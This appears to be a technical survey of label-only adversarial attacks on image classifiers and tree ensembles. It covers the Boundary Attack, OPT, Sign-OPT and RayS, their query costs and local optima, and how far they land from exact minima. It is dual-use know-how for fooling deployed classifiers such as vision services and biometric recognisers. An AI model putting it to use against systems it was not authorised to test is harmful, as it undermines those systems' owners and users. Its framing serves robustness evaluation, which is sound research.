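# Gradient-free search for adversarial examples along a classifier's decision boundary

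## How can a search follow a decision boundary when it sees only labels?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label, although a person would see no reason for the switch. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a well-known image network that labels a photograph "tiger cat" but can label it "bus" after a small, specific change to the pixel values. The weakness predates modern networks, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations to work on spam filters in 2004. It lists later ones in speech recognition, video, malware detection and text.

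An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is 784 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, 3,072 for the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, and roughly 150,000 for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. The classifier divides this space into regions that each have a single label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. In a network that scores every label and returns the highest-scoring one, the boundary between two labels is the set of points where their scores are equal. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes the boundary as a surface of $d-1$ dimensions and notes that the shortest path from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle.

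Distortion is the size of the change made to the input, measured here by its L2 (Euclidean) length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, unless another measure is named. The smallest distortion that changes the label is the distance from the input to the nearest piece of boundary, which is a natural measure of how robust the classifier is at that input. A search can only give an upper bound on this distance. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 3, the boundary is at least that close, but another piece of it may lie at distance 1. A search that stops too early therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. For one image in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019), a standard attack that looks for any mislabelled point within a distance of 0.5 returned a change of length 0.494, while the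 paper's direct search for the boundary found it at 0.178.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in what the attacker can learn from the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, in one backward pass through the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, and each input and its answer make up a query. Some services return scores or probabilities, so the attacker can still estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing the input slightly and observing how the score changes. NIST calls these attacks score-based. It uses "decision-based" only for attacks in which the model returns just its top answer, called the hard label.

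At almost every point in the input space, a small change leaves the label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing about which way to move. Queries are informative only near the decision boundary, and even there an attacker who wants any wrong label learns only whether the label changed, which is a single bit per query.

People search using labels alone for two reasons. First, deployed systems often return only a label to outside users. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give cloud vision services and biometric recognisers as examples. Second, even an evaluator who owns the model may find that its gradients are misleading or don't exist.

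Defensive distillation is the standard example of a defence that makes gradients misleading. It trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and in early tests it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The second network's probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of its error shrank to almost nothing. When attackers used the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed, their success rate returned to almost 100%. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the defence hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Brendel and colleagues attacked distilled networks using only labels, so masking could not affect the search. On MNIST, the median squared distortion per pixel was 0.0042 for the distilled network and 0.0036 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.000013 and 0.0000056, and because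 these distortions are squared, the change to the image was only about one and a half times as long for the distilled network. They judge the sizes fairly similar, and even the CIFAR-10 difference is far from the near-immunity that the failed gradient attacks had suggested.

Other models, such as gradient boosting decision trees, have no gradient to mask. The "gradient" in the name refers to how they are trained. Such a model adds up the results of many yes-or-no rules, so its output is constant over small boxes of input space and jumps between them. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) attacked these models using only their labels. On an MNIST tree model with 98% accuracy, they reached an average distortion of 0.61 after about 5,000 queries per image and 0.55 after about 32,000.

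### From the smallest change to the shortest ray

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_0$ for the original input and $y_0$ for its correct label. The minimum-distortion problem is

$$\min_{x}\ \|x-x_0\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\neq y_0 .$$

An attacker with gradients replaces the condition $f(x)\neq y_0$ with a loss that falls smoothly as the wrong label's score rises relative to the correct label's, then minimizes it by gradient descent. With only labels, the loss becomes a step function, which is flat on both sides of the boundary and so gives no direction to descend.

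Cheng and colleagues got round this by changing what the search varies. Instead of moving a point, they turn a direction. Let $\theta$ be a unit vector, and follow the ray from $x_0$ along it until the label changes. The length of that walk is the boundary distance,

$$g(\theta)=\inf\{\lambda>0:\ f(x_0+\lambda\theta)\neq y_0\},$$

and the problem becomes to minimise $g(\theta)$ over all directions. The symbol "inf" picks out the first place on the ray where the label differs. If the ray never leaves the original region within the range of legal pixel values, $g(\theta)$ counts as infinite. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$, in a so-called targeted attack, replaces the condition by $f(x_0+\lambda\theta)=t$.

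Searching over directions still finds the nearest adversarial example. That example lies in some direction from $x_0$, and it must be the first boundary crossing in that direction, since an earlier crossing would be nearer. The best direction $\theta^*$ therefore gives the nearest adversarial example as $x_0+g(\theta^*)\theta^*$.

Unlike the label, which is either right or wrong, $g(\theta)$ is a distance, and it usually changes only slightly when $\theta$ turns slightly. Cheng and colleagues plot this for small two-dimensional classifiers, including a tree model, where the boundary distance changes continuously even though the label jumps. But $g$ can also jump when a ray just grazes a bulge in the boundary. A tiny turn can then make the ray miss the bulge, so that $g$ becomes the distance to whatever part of the boundary lies behind it.

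The choice of direction matters a great deal because parts of the boundary lie close to the image, but a random direction rarely leads to one. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that in most randomly chosen cross-sections of the input space, the boundary is far from the image. Similarly, Brendel and colleagues report that attacks that move along a random direction find changes orders of magnitude larger than those found by attacks that use gradients.

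### Measuring the distance along one ray

No formula gives $g(\theta)$; the attacker has to find it with queries. For a fresh direction Cheng and colleagues proceed in two stages. A coarse scan tests the points at distances $s, 2s, 3s$ and so on until the label changes, which traps the boundary between the last two points. A binary search then tests the midpoint of that interval, keeps the half whose ends carry different labels, and repeats until the interval is shorter than a tolerance $\tau$. It returns the far end, so that the answer is always a true adversarial example. The number of queries is

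$$\left\lceil \frac{g(\theta)}{s}\right\rceil+\left\lceil \log_2\frac{s}{\tau}\right\rceil .$$

If the boundary is at distance 1.98, the scan step $s$ is 0.05 and the tolerance $\tau$ is 0.001, the scan uses 40 queries and the binary search uses 6. Halving $\tau$ adds only one query. Halving $s$ doubles the number of scan queries and saves only one in the binary search.

Once the search is under way, it can skip most of the scan. Each new direction differs little from the old one, so the old distance $v$ is a good guess for the new distance. The attacker tests the new ray at $v$, moves outward or inward by 1% at a time until the label changes, and then bisects the interval between the last two points. With $v=2$ and the same tolerance, this takes about 7 queries if the distance to the boundary has changed by less than 1%.

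Without the scan, binary search still finds a point where the ray crosses the boundary, but not necessarily the first, because a ray may cross more than once. It does use fewer queries. If the attacker already holds an adversarial point at distance 20 on the ray, bisecting the whole segment down to 0.001 takes 15 queries instead of 46.

If the label along a ray is wrong between distances 1.1 and 1.4, right from 1.4 to 3.1, and wrong beyond that, a binary search can miss the nearer wrong stretch. Starting from an adversarial point at distance 4, it tests 2, gets the original label, and discards everything nearer than 2. It settles on 3.1, so the reported distortion is almost three times too large. A scan in steps of 0.2 would have found the nearer stretch at 1.2, but a scan in steps of 0.5 would have tested 1.0 and 1.5 and missed it. A scan is sure to find only stretches of wrong label at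 least as long as its step. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in a footnote to *Sign-OPT* that binary search is valid only within a small local region and that the general case needs the fine-grained scan first.

How often a ray crosses the boundary more than once is only partly known. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10 and tracked its output along straight lines between images. Most lines crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times, more often for test images than for training images. When they joined every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set, 11% of the lines left the "ship" region and came back. This figure should not be carried over to ImageNet, because the network had only two classes and took 200 numbers as input, and because lines between two real images are not the rays an attack follows.

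*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), a widely used label-only attack, bisects the whole segment back to the original image without scanning it, so it can make the error just described. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), an attack on classifiers of tabular data, widens a radius until the label changes, then bisects.

### The Boundary Attack: a walk that keeps what works

The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, was the first label-only attack to work on networks of ImageNet size. It predates the boundary-distance formulation by a few months and does not use it. The attack starts with an input that is already mislabelled, however far it is from the original, and gradually moves it closer.

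In an untargeted attack, the attacker starts by filling an image with random pixel values between 0 and 255, and redraws them until the classifier gives a label other than the original. A targeted attack can start from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. Each round then repeats the same steps, starting from the current adversarial image, which lies at distance $D$ from the original.

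1. Draw a random vector with independent Gaussian entries, scale it to a length of $\delta D$, add it to the current point, and pull the result back onto the sphere of radius $D$ around the original. The point has moved sideways and is no nearer than before.
2. Query it. If the original label has come back, reject the move and draw again.
3. If the point is still mislabelled, move it straight toward the original by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance, and query again.
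4. If it is mislabelled there too, keep it as the new current point. Otherwise stay at the old one.

With $D=10$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, an accepted round moves about 1 sideways and 0.1 inward, so the next round starts from a distance of 9.9. The distance never grows, and the attacker can stop at any time with a valid adversarial example.

The two step sizes adapt during the walk. At a small enough scale the boundary looks flat, and a random sideways step from a point on a flat surface lands on either side about equally often. Brendel and colleagues therefore track how many sideways steps stay mislabelled. If much less than 50% do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, so they reduce the sideways step size $\delta$. If the share is near 50% or above, they increase it. They adjust the inward fraction $\epsilon$ in the same way, using its own success rate. As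 the walk nears the original, only smaller and smaller inward steps succeed, and the attack has converged when $\epsilon$ approaches zero. $\epsilon$ must approach zero because, at a point with no nearer boundary close by, the sphere around the original only touches the boundary, and practically every sideways step falls back into the original region.

This search needs only labels from the model, but it takes many queries. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a stronger gradient-based method that later work uses as the reference, needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needs so many queries mostly because it discards information. A rejected step shows that the boundary lies between two points,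 but the attack doesn't use this to choose later steps. Xu and colleagues identify this failure to use past queries as the main weakness of the early random-walk attacks.

The Boundary Attack's median squared distortion per pixel on ResNet-50 was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, against $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for Carlini–Wagner and $7.5\times10^{-8}$ for DeepFool, which both use gradients. The Carlini–Wagner figure may be too high. Cheng and colleagues objected in 2018 that Brendel's group had run that attack with one fixed setting of its main parameter. When they tuned the parameter for each image, Carlini–Wagner reached an average distortion of 1.94 on ResNet-50, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after some 260,000 queries. However, they stopped the Boundary Attack at about a fifth of the queries that Brendel's group had given it. In both comparisons, the Boundary Attack used labels alone to find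 changes of the same order of magnitude as the gradient-based attacks did, though it needed many queries.

### OPT: a slope from many distances

Cheng and colleagues built their attack, which later papers call OPT, directly on $g(\theta)$. If the boundary distance changes smoothly as the direction turns, it has a slope, and the attacker can estimate it. Draw a random Gaussian vector $u$, turn the direction slightly toward it, and compare the two distances:

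$$\hat g=\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u ,$$

where $g$ first rescales its argument to unit length and $\beta$ is small, 0.005 in their experiments. This is a finite difference. When the turn makes the boundary more distant, $\hat g$ points along $u$; when it brings the boundary nearer, $\hat g$ points the other way, and in both cases its length reflects how fast the distance changes. A single random vector gives a very noisy answer, so OPT averages over 20 of them. It then turns the direction against the estimated slope, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\hat g$, and picks the step size $\eta$ by trying several and measuring $g$ for each.

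Estimating the slope takes many queries because both distances in the numerator come from binary searches, and dividing by $\beta$ magnifies their errors. When $\beta$ is 0.005, a tolerance of 0.001 can put an error of 0.2 into the estimated slope. A tolerance of 0.00001 reduces that error to 0.002, but raises the number of queries for one nearby distance in the earlier example from 7 to 13. One slope estimate using twenty turns then takes 260 queries, before the attacker has moved.

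Unlike the random walk, OPT has a convergence guarantee. If $g$ is smooth enough and the attacker measures it precisely enough, OPT reaches a direction where the gradient of $g$ has length at most $\rho$ within a number of steps proportional to $d/\rho^2$. This does not bound the distance, because the gradient is also nearly zero at a local optimum, where no small turn improves the direction although a better one exists elsewhere.

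On MNIST, OPT needed about 52,000 queries to reach an average distortion of 1.05, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. On ImageNet, OPT's average distortion was 4.71 after 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after 123,000. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the two were about equally efficient at first, and OPT ended with slightly worse distortion, 0.230 compared with 0.212, though it used fewer queries.

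### Sign-OPT: one query per turn

The step from OPT to Sign-OPT, a year later and from largely the same group, rests on an observation about what a slope estimate needs. To know whether a small turn helps, the attacker does not have to measure the new boundary distance. It is enough to go out along the new ray exactly as far as the old boundary distance and ask for the label there:

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)\big)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } f\big(x_0+g(\theta)\,\theta'\big)=y_0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \theta'=\frac{\theta+\beta u}{\|\theta+\beta u\|}.$$

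If the queried point keeps the original label, the boundary on the new ray lies further out and the turn was bad; if the label has changed, the ray has already crossed the boundary and the turn was good. This test takes one query instead of a binary search. Only a changed label is conclusive, because a ray can cross the boundary more than once. It proves that the first crossing is no further away than before, whereas an unchanged label could also mean that the ray has left the original region and returned to it. This should be rare for a very small turn on a smooth boundary.

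Sign-OPT runs this test on 200 random vectors, multiplies each by the resulting sign, and treats the sum as the slope. It then moves the search direction opposite to that sum, choosing the step size as OPT does, and measures the new boundary distance by binary search. NIST summarises the method as using signs instead of binary searches, but this is true only of the slope estimate. To choose a starting direction, Sign-OPT measures the boundary distance along 100 random directions and keeps the direction with the shortest distance.

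Throwing away the size of each difference sounds reckless. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how much it costs. They measure quality by the cosine of the angle between the estimated slope and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. For $q$ random vectors at right angles to each other, the expected square of this cosine is

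$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2]=\frac1d\left(\frac2\pi(q-1)+1\right).$$

With $q=200$, the typical cosine is about 0.20 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions. For ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000, it is 0.03, an angle of 88 degrees. The attacker still descends, even though each step is almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent.

For a fixed number of random vectors, the sign trick reduces accuracy only modestly, although Ma and colleagues call the reduction significant. Exact differences along the same 200 vectors would give a cosine of $\sqrt{200/3072}$, or 0.26, so the signs keep about four fifths of it. For a fixed number of queries, the sign trick is more accurate. On CIFAR-10, OPT's 20 exact differences give a cosine of about 0.08 and take 260 queries in the example above, while 200 signs give 0.20 and take 200 queries. The space has so many dimensions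 that the number of vectors tried matters more than the precision of each measurement.

The measured gains are consistent with this. The table gives the average distortions that Cheng and colleagues report for untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset in their Sign-OPT experiments.

| Attack | MNIST, 14,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 queries | ImageNet, 30,000 queries | ImageNet, 160,000 queries |
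|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.13 | 0.78 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 1.76 | 0.33 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 1.09 | 0.13 | 2.99 | 1.21 |
| Carlini–Wagner (uses gradients, no query limit) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.51 |

On two of the three datasets, the label-only attack found smaller changes than the attack with full access to the model, but this does not show that labels work better than gradients. On CIFAR-10 networks of the same design and accuracy, Carlini–Wagner reached 0.10 in the 2018 experiments and 0.25 in the later ones. Each set of experiments drew its own 100 images, but a gap that wide more likely reflects how carefully each group tuned the gradient attack. Sign-OPT's 0.13 is slightly worse than the better-tuned result of 0.10. The distance found by a poorly tuned run of a strong attack can easily be mistaken for the true distance to the boundary.

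These methods, published from 2017 to 2020, started the field but are no longer the state of the art. Most of their successors keep $g(\theta)$ and improve the search built around it. Ma and colleagues take an initial estimate of the slope from a similar model that the attacker owns, then use queries to correct it. Xu and colleagues add momentum by estimating the slope at a direction slightly ahead of the current one, extrapolated from earlier moves. They report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *GuidedRay* (2026) further develops the search for directions in targeted attacks.

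### What "gradient-free" means

The literature uses "gradient-free" loosely. Cheng and colleagues took OPT's slope estimate from the Randomized Gradient-Free method, which estimates gradients rather than being given them. It is more helpful to reserve the term for a search that compares candidates, keeps the better one, and never estimates a slope. A gradient-estimating search combines many labels to estimate either which way the boundary distance falls or the boundary's normal vector, the direction perpendicular to the surface.

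By that standard, the Boundary Attack is gradient-free, while OPT and Sign-OPT estimate gradients. Sign-OPT counts as gradient-estimating because it adds 200 sign tests into one vector and moves along it, though each test alone is only a comparison. HopSkipJumpAttack also estimates gradients, since it estimates the boundary's normal vector. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, divides the field the same way. It finds that gradient-estimating attacks are better at minimizing the change, and that gradient-free ones tend to do better when the task is only to stay within a fixed budget, especially one that limits the largest change to any single pixel.

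Suya and colleagues also write that estimating gradients makes no sense for models that have none. OPT can still attack decision trees because it estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, not how the tree's output changes with the input. The output has no useful slope, but the distance can have one almost everywhere, with kinks where the ray passes from one flat face of a box to the next.

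*RayS* (2020) is the clearest gradient-free descendant of the boundary-distance formulation. It considers only directions in which every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down. It starts with all pixels going up, then tries flipping the sign of the change in one half of the image, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on to finer blocks, keeping each flip that brings the boundary nearer. It uses no $\beta$, averaging or slope estimate. It handles only untargeted attacks under the largest-single-change measure.

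Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that a RayS-style search, given enough queries, approximately recovers the signs of the true gradient. The pixels it ends up increasing are mostly those whose increase raises the model's error. This would be unsurprising, since the search keeps a sign flip only if it shortens the distance to the boundary. A gradient-free search can thus find roughly the gradient's direction without computing the gradient. It doesn't need the gradient to be informative, because it only compares boundary distances, and these comparisons remain valid where the boundary has a kink or the model's gradients vanish.

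## Do these searches get stuck, and how far from the best answer?

Two dimensions are enough to show how a search gets stuck in a local optimum. Suppose an input has just two features, so that a single angle $\varphi$ fixes the direction, and suppose the boundary distance is

$$g(\varphi)=1-0.2\cos\varphi-0.3\cos 3\varphi .$$

The original input then sits in a region with three bulges, and the boundary is closer between them. The slope of $g$ is $0.2\sin\varphi+0.9\sin3\varphi$, which is zero at six angles. Three are ridges, where the boundary is locally farthest away, at 180° ($g=1.5$) and ±64° ($g=1.21$). The other three are dips, at $\varphi=0$ ($g=0.5$), which is the best direction, and near ±116° ($g$ about 0.79). A search that ends in either of the dips near ±116° reports a distortion 59% too large.

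Extra queries do not help the search. At 116°, turning 10° either way raises the distance to 0.83, so every small turn makes the result worse, and even a perfect slope estimate would be zero. To find a distance below 0.79, the search would have to turn at least 88° in a single step, past the ridge at 64°.

The starting angle therefore determines the outcome. Any start between −64° and 64° leads downhill to the best direction. That range covers 35% of the circle, so one run from a random angle succeeds 35% of the time. Eight runs all fail with probability $0.645^8$, or 3%, so the best of eight finds the true minimum about 97% of the time.

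Those odds depend on what fraction of starts lead to the best direction. If only 1% did, eight runs would have an 8% chance of finding it, and the attacker would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. The attacker can't tell from the results which case applies, because eight runs that all miss the best direction and stop at 0.79 look like a search that has converged on the right answer.

Researchers can't plot $g$ for an image with 784 or 3,072 pixel values, but they can run the same attack many times and check whether the results match. On a model small enough for a solver to compute the true minimum, they can also compare the attack's result with that minimum.

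### Four hundred starts on one image

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (*BOSH*, 2019) attacked one MNIST digit from about 400 random starting points. The final distortions ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 for Sign-OPT, which uses only predicted labels, and from 1.41 to 1.47 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients. Against a gradient boosting decision tree (GBDT), Sign-OPT's final distortions ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

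An unlucky run of Sign-OPT overstated the minimum distance by at least 14% on the neural network and by a factor of at least three on the tree model. These are lower limits, because the best of 400 runs may have missed the true minimum.

Xiao and colleagues attribute Sign-OPT's wider spread to limits on where it can move. Sign-OPT stays on the boundary, while Carlini–Wagner can get around a ridge by passing through the regions on either side of the boundary. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The spread could also come from Sign-OPT's very noisy slope estimates, if runs stall at different points on one shallow slope. A histogram of final distances can't show whether the searches ended in many different dips or stopped before reaching the bottom of the same one.

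The best Sign-OPT run found an adversarial example at a distance of 1.36, and every Carlini–Wagner run ended at least 3.7% farther out. The Carlini–Wagner runs fell within a narrow range, yet none had found the minimum. They may all have settled in the same local minimum, or a setting they shared, such as the weight the attack gives to misclassification, may have kept them slightly too far out. In either case, agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is right.

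One image can show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and an image used to illustrate a paper's case for a remedy may well have a wide spread. Results on 100 MNIST images give some broader support. Sign-OPT's average distortion was 1.07 from a single start and 0.91 from the best of 100 starts, so the single-start average was about 18% above the best found, and possibly further above the true minimum.

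Their pictures of the boundary call for more caution. They drew two-dimensional slices by taking two directions where separate runs had ended and plotting the boundary in the plane through both. This guarantees two dips in the picture, as they point out, so the slice for the neural network doesn't show how often an image has more than one. The slice for the tree model contains many more dips, but some of those may not be local optima, since the lowest point of a dip within the plane can still have lower points next to it outside the plane.

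### Pairs that stay hard

In a targeted attack, the attacker has to pick a starting image from the target class. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, studied how much that choice affects the result. They ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10 and called a pair of original and starting images a hard case if an attack could not get the distortion below 0.9 in 50,000 queries. This threshold is generous, since earlier papers had reported distortions below 0.3 after 10,000 queries for both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack.

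All three attacks had hard cases, and some combinations of classes produced far more of them than others. In the plotted example, the two slope-estimating attacks tried to make the classifier label an image of a car as "dog". The distortion levelled off, and raising the budget from 50,000 to 100,000 queries did not reduce it further.

A search can end at a high distortion without being stuck, because the nearest "dog" region may be that far from this particular car. But the true minimum distance does not depend on where the attacker starts. Vo and colleagues attacked the same car from two different photographs of dogs and got very different distortions, so at least the worse of each pair of runs had missed the minimum. The Boundary Attack did better from the first photograph, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack did better from the second, so an attacker can't just find one good starting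 image and use it for every attack. When they took 100 hard pairs for each attack and replaced the starting image with ten others, the final distortion again varied widely.

Adding a different kind of search, BlockDescent, which changes square patches of the image (explained in a later section), cut the number of hard cases roughly tenfold at thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1. Most of the hard cases therefore had a nearer adversarial example that the original attacks had failed to find.

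Vo and colleagues offer two reasons for the failures, and each needs a different remedy. A search stuck in a true local optimum has to jump or start again. On a plateau, better directions exist close by, but the slope is so small that noise in the estimate swamps it, so more queries per estimate would help in principle. A plot of distortion against queries is flat in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

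To show the first mechanism alone, they built a toy classifier with two inputs, whose boundary is the curve

$$z_2=(z_1-2)(z_1-1)^2(z_1+1)^3 .$$

The decision boundary is a curve, with the target class above it and the original input below. It has two valleys, one about 2.0 deep near $z_1=0.1$ and one about 2.9 deep near $z_1=1.7$, with a hump between them that rises to zero at $z_1=1$. In 100,000 runs of each attack, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the target-class point nearest the original input, and HopSkipJumpAttack found it in 2.5% of runs.

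All the runs began at the same point and differed only in their random draws, so these percentages do not measure how often an attack fails from a typical start. On the worked curve above, 100,000 careful descents from 100° would all fail and 100,000 from 30° would all succeed, though a descent from a random angle has a 35% chance of success. Vo and colleagues note that a different starting point can lead all three attacks to the global minimum. The toy example does show that the randomness inside these attacks rarely frees a stuck search. Even the Boundary Attack, which draws a fresh random step every round, cannot climb the hump because it keeps only steps that bring it closer.

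### Exact answers for small neural networks

Comparing runs can show that some of them failed, but measuring how far the best run is from the true minimum requires computing that minimum.

It is possible to prove which adversarial example is nearest for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and finding the nearest input with a different label is a routine problem. The search is difficult because the number of on–off patterns doubles with every undecided unit. A mixed-integer program gives each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 or 1. The solver splits the patterns into groups, computes a lower bound on the distance for each group, and discards every group whose bound is larger than the distance to the best adversarial example so far. When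 no remaining group can contain a closer example, the best one found is provably the nearest.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made this work for some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely by proving in advance that most units stay on or stay off for every small change to the input. They checked whether an adversarial example existed within a fixed distance of each test image, and found more than a strong gradient attack did.

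Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Measurements of the true minimum distance to an adversarial example therefore come from small models.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a network with fewer than 100 hidden units that classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They attacked ten digits toward each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases. In each case, the Carlini–Wagner attack produced a first adversarial example. A solver then checked whether a closer one existed within a trial distance, and a binary search on that distance found the smallest distance to within 0.001. They measured distortion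 by the largest change to any pixel and, separately, by the sum of all the changes.

For the largest-change measure, the true minimum was on average 11.6% below what Carlini–Wagner had found, both on the ordinary network and on a second copy trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. For the sum of changes on the second network, it was 6.3% below. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower. The averages also leave out the cases that the solver could not finish, which were not a random selection. On the ordinary network, the solver finished 38 of 90 cases under the largest-change measure. The average Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.042 in those cases, compared with 0.063 over all 90. The error on the more distant cases is unknown.

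Carlini and colleagues then used the known minima to find out why the attack had missed them. Gradient descent reached the true nearest example if they first moved the starting point a small step toward it, but taking random steps first hardly improved the result. As in the worked curve, a better dip exists and ordinary descent reaches its bottom once inside, but here the range of good starts is so narrow that random starts seldom land in it. A handful of restarts may therefore not always be enough.

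When the attack did badly toward one wrong label, it also tended to do badly toward others from the same image. For one digit, a 9, the true minima on the robustly trained network were between 21% and 47% lower than the attack's results. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest adversarial example for most of the labels, so the descent started in the wrong direction.

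Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, with about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and small networks of three designs, each trained in three ways. For every image, they ran six gradient-based attacks and a simple random-noise attack, kept the smallest change that any of them found, and compared it with the exact minimum under the largest-change measure. Together, the attacks overestimated the distance by only 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to their distances predicted the true ones with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, so an evaluator could correct for most of the error.

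This is the most encouraging result in the literature on how close attacks come, but it describes the best of seven attacks rather than a single run of one. The networks were also weak, and the ordinarily trained ones classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi excluded images for which the solver did not reach a proven optimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10.

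Neither comparison included a label-only attack. For such attacks on neural networks, the evidence about the size of the error is indirect. Single runs of Sign-OPT on MNIST find perturbations that are at least 18% too long on average, and the error is much larger in the hard cases of Vo and colleagues. The examples and exact distances that Marro and Lombardi released as UG100 would allow a direct test.

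### Why tree boundaries have so many dips

A GBDT model is an ensemble of decision trees, and its output is constant within small boxes of input space. Each rule in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, so every face of a box is perpendicular to one axis. The decision boundary is made of these faces, so it has steps where another classifier's boundary might slant.

Suppose the original input is at the origin of a plane and the label changes wherever one of three conditions holds: $x_1\ge1$ and $x_2\ge6$, or $x_1\ge3$ and $x_2\ge4$, or $x_1\ge5$ and $x_2\ge1$. The boundary is a staircase whose corners stick out toward the origin at (1, 6), (3, 4) and (5, 1), at distances of 6.08, 5 and 5.10. The inner corners between them, at (3, 6) and (5, 4), are farther away, at 6.71 and 6.40. Each protruding corner is a local optimum, because the boundary recedes from the origin whichever way a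 search leaves it. A straight slanting boundary would have a single nearest point, but a staircase has a local optimum at every step, and an ensemble of hundreds of trees has a great many steps.

In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) draw a similar boundary from three small trees and trace where a label-only search would go. The search gets stuck at one corner because the only path along the boundary to the next, better corner first leads farther from the original input.

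The corners cause a second difficulty, which grows with the number of features. Suppose the label changes only when $k$ features have all passed their thresholds, and let $a_j$ be the distance that feature $j$ has to travel. A ray in direction $\theta$ enters the region when the slowest feature arrives, so

$$g(\theta)=\max_{j\le k}\ \frac{a_j}{\theta_j}.$$

Near a corner, the $k$ ratios are almost equal. With ten features, a turn that speeds up nine and slows down the tenth makes the distance longer. A random turn shortens the distance only if it helps all $k$ features at once, which happens roughly once in $2^k$ tries, or about once in 1,000 for ten features. Nearly all of Sign-OPT's 200 test turns would then lengthen the distance. Adding up 200 random vectors with the same sign gives another random vector, so the estimated slope is noise. The search stalls even if it is still far from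 any local minimum.

Mixed-integer programming also gives the exact minimum for tree ensembles, where the yes-or-no variables represent thresholds and leaves instead of ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues computed this minimum for GBDT models on several datasets and ran Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack on the same models. The table gives average L2 distortions, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and each attack's overestimate of the minimum in brackets. The last row is for a model trained to resist attacks.

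| Dataset | Features | True minimum | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.280 | 0.310 (1.1×) | 0.370 (1.3×) |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.073 | 0.106 (1.5×) | 0.123 (1.7×) |
| ijcnn | 22 | 0.043 | 0.051 (1.2×) | 0.052 (1.2×) |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 784 | 0.183 | 2.18 (12×) | 2.45 (13×) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.049 | 0.870 (18×) | 0.581 (12×) |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.043 | 1.20 (28×) | 1.45 (34×) |
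| MNIST, robust training | 784 | 0.670 | 3.08 (4.6×) | 3.04 (4.5×) |

The label-only attacks come fairly close to the true distance with a couple of dozen features or fewer, but are useless for measuring it with 784. Someone who relied on Sign-OPT would conclude that the ordinary MNIST model withstands changes 28 times as large as it really does.

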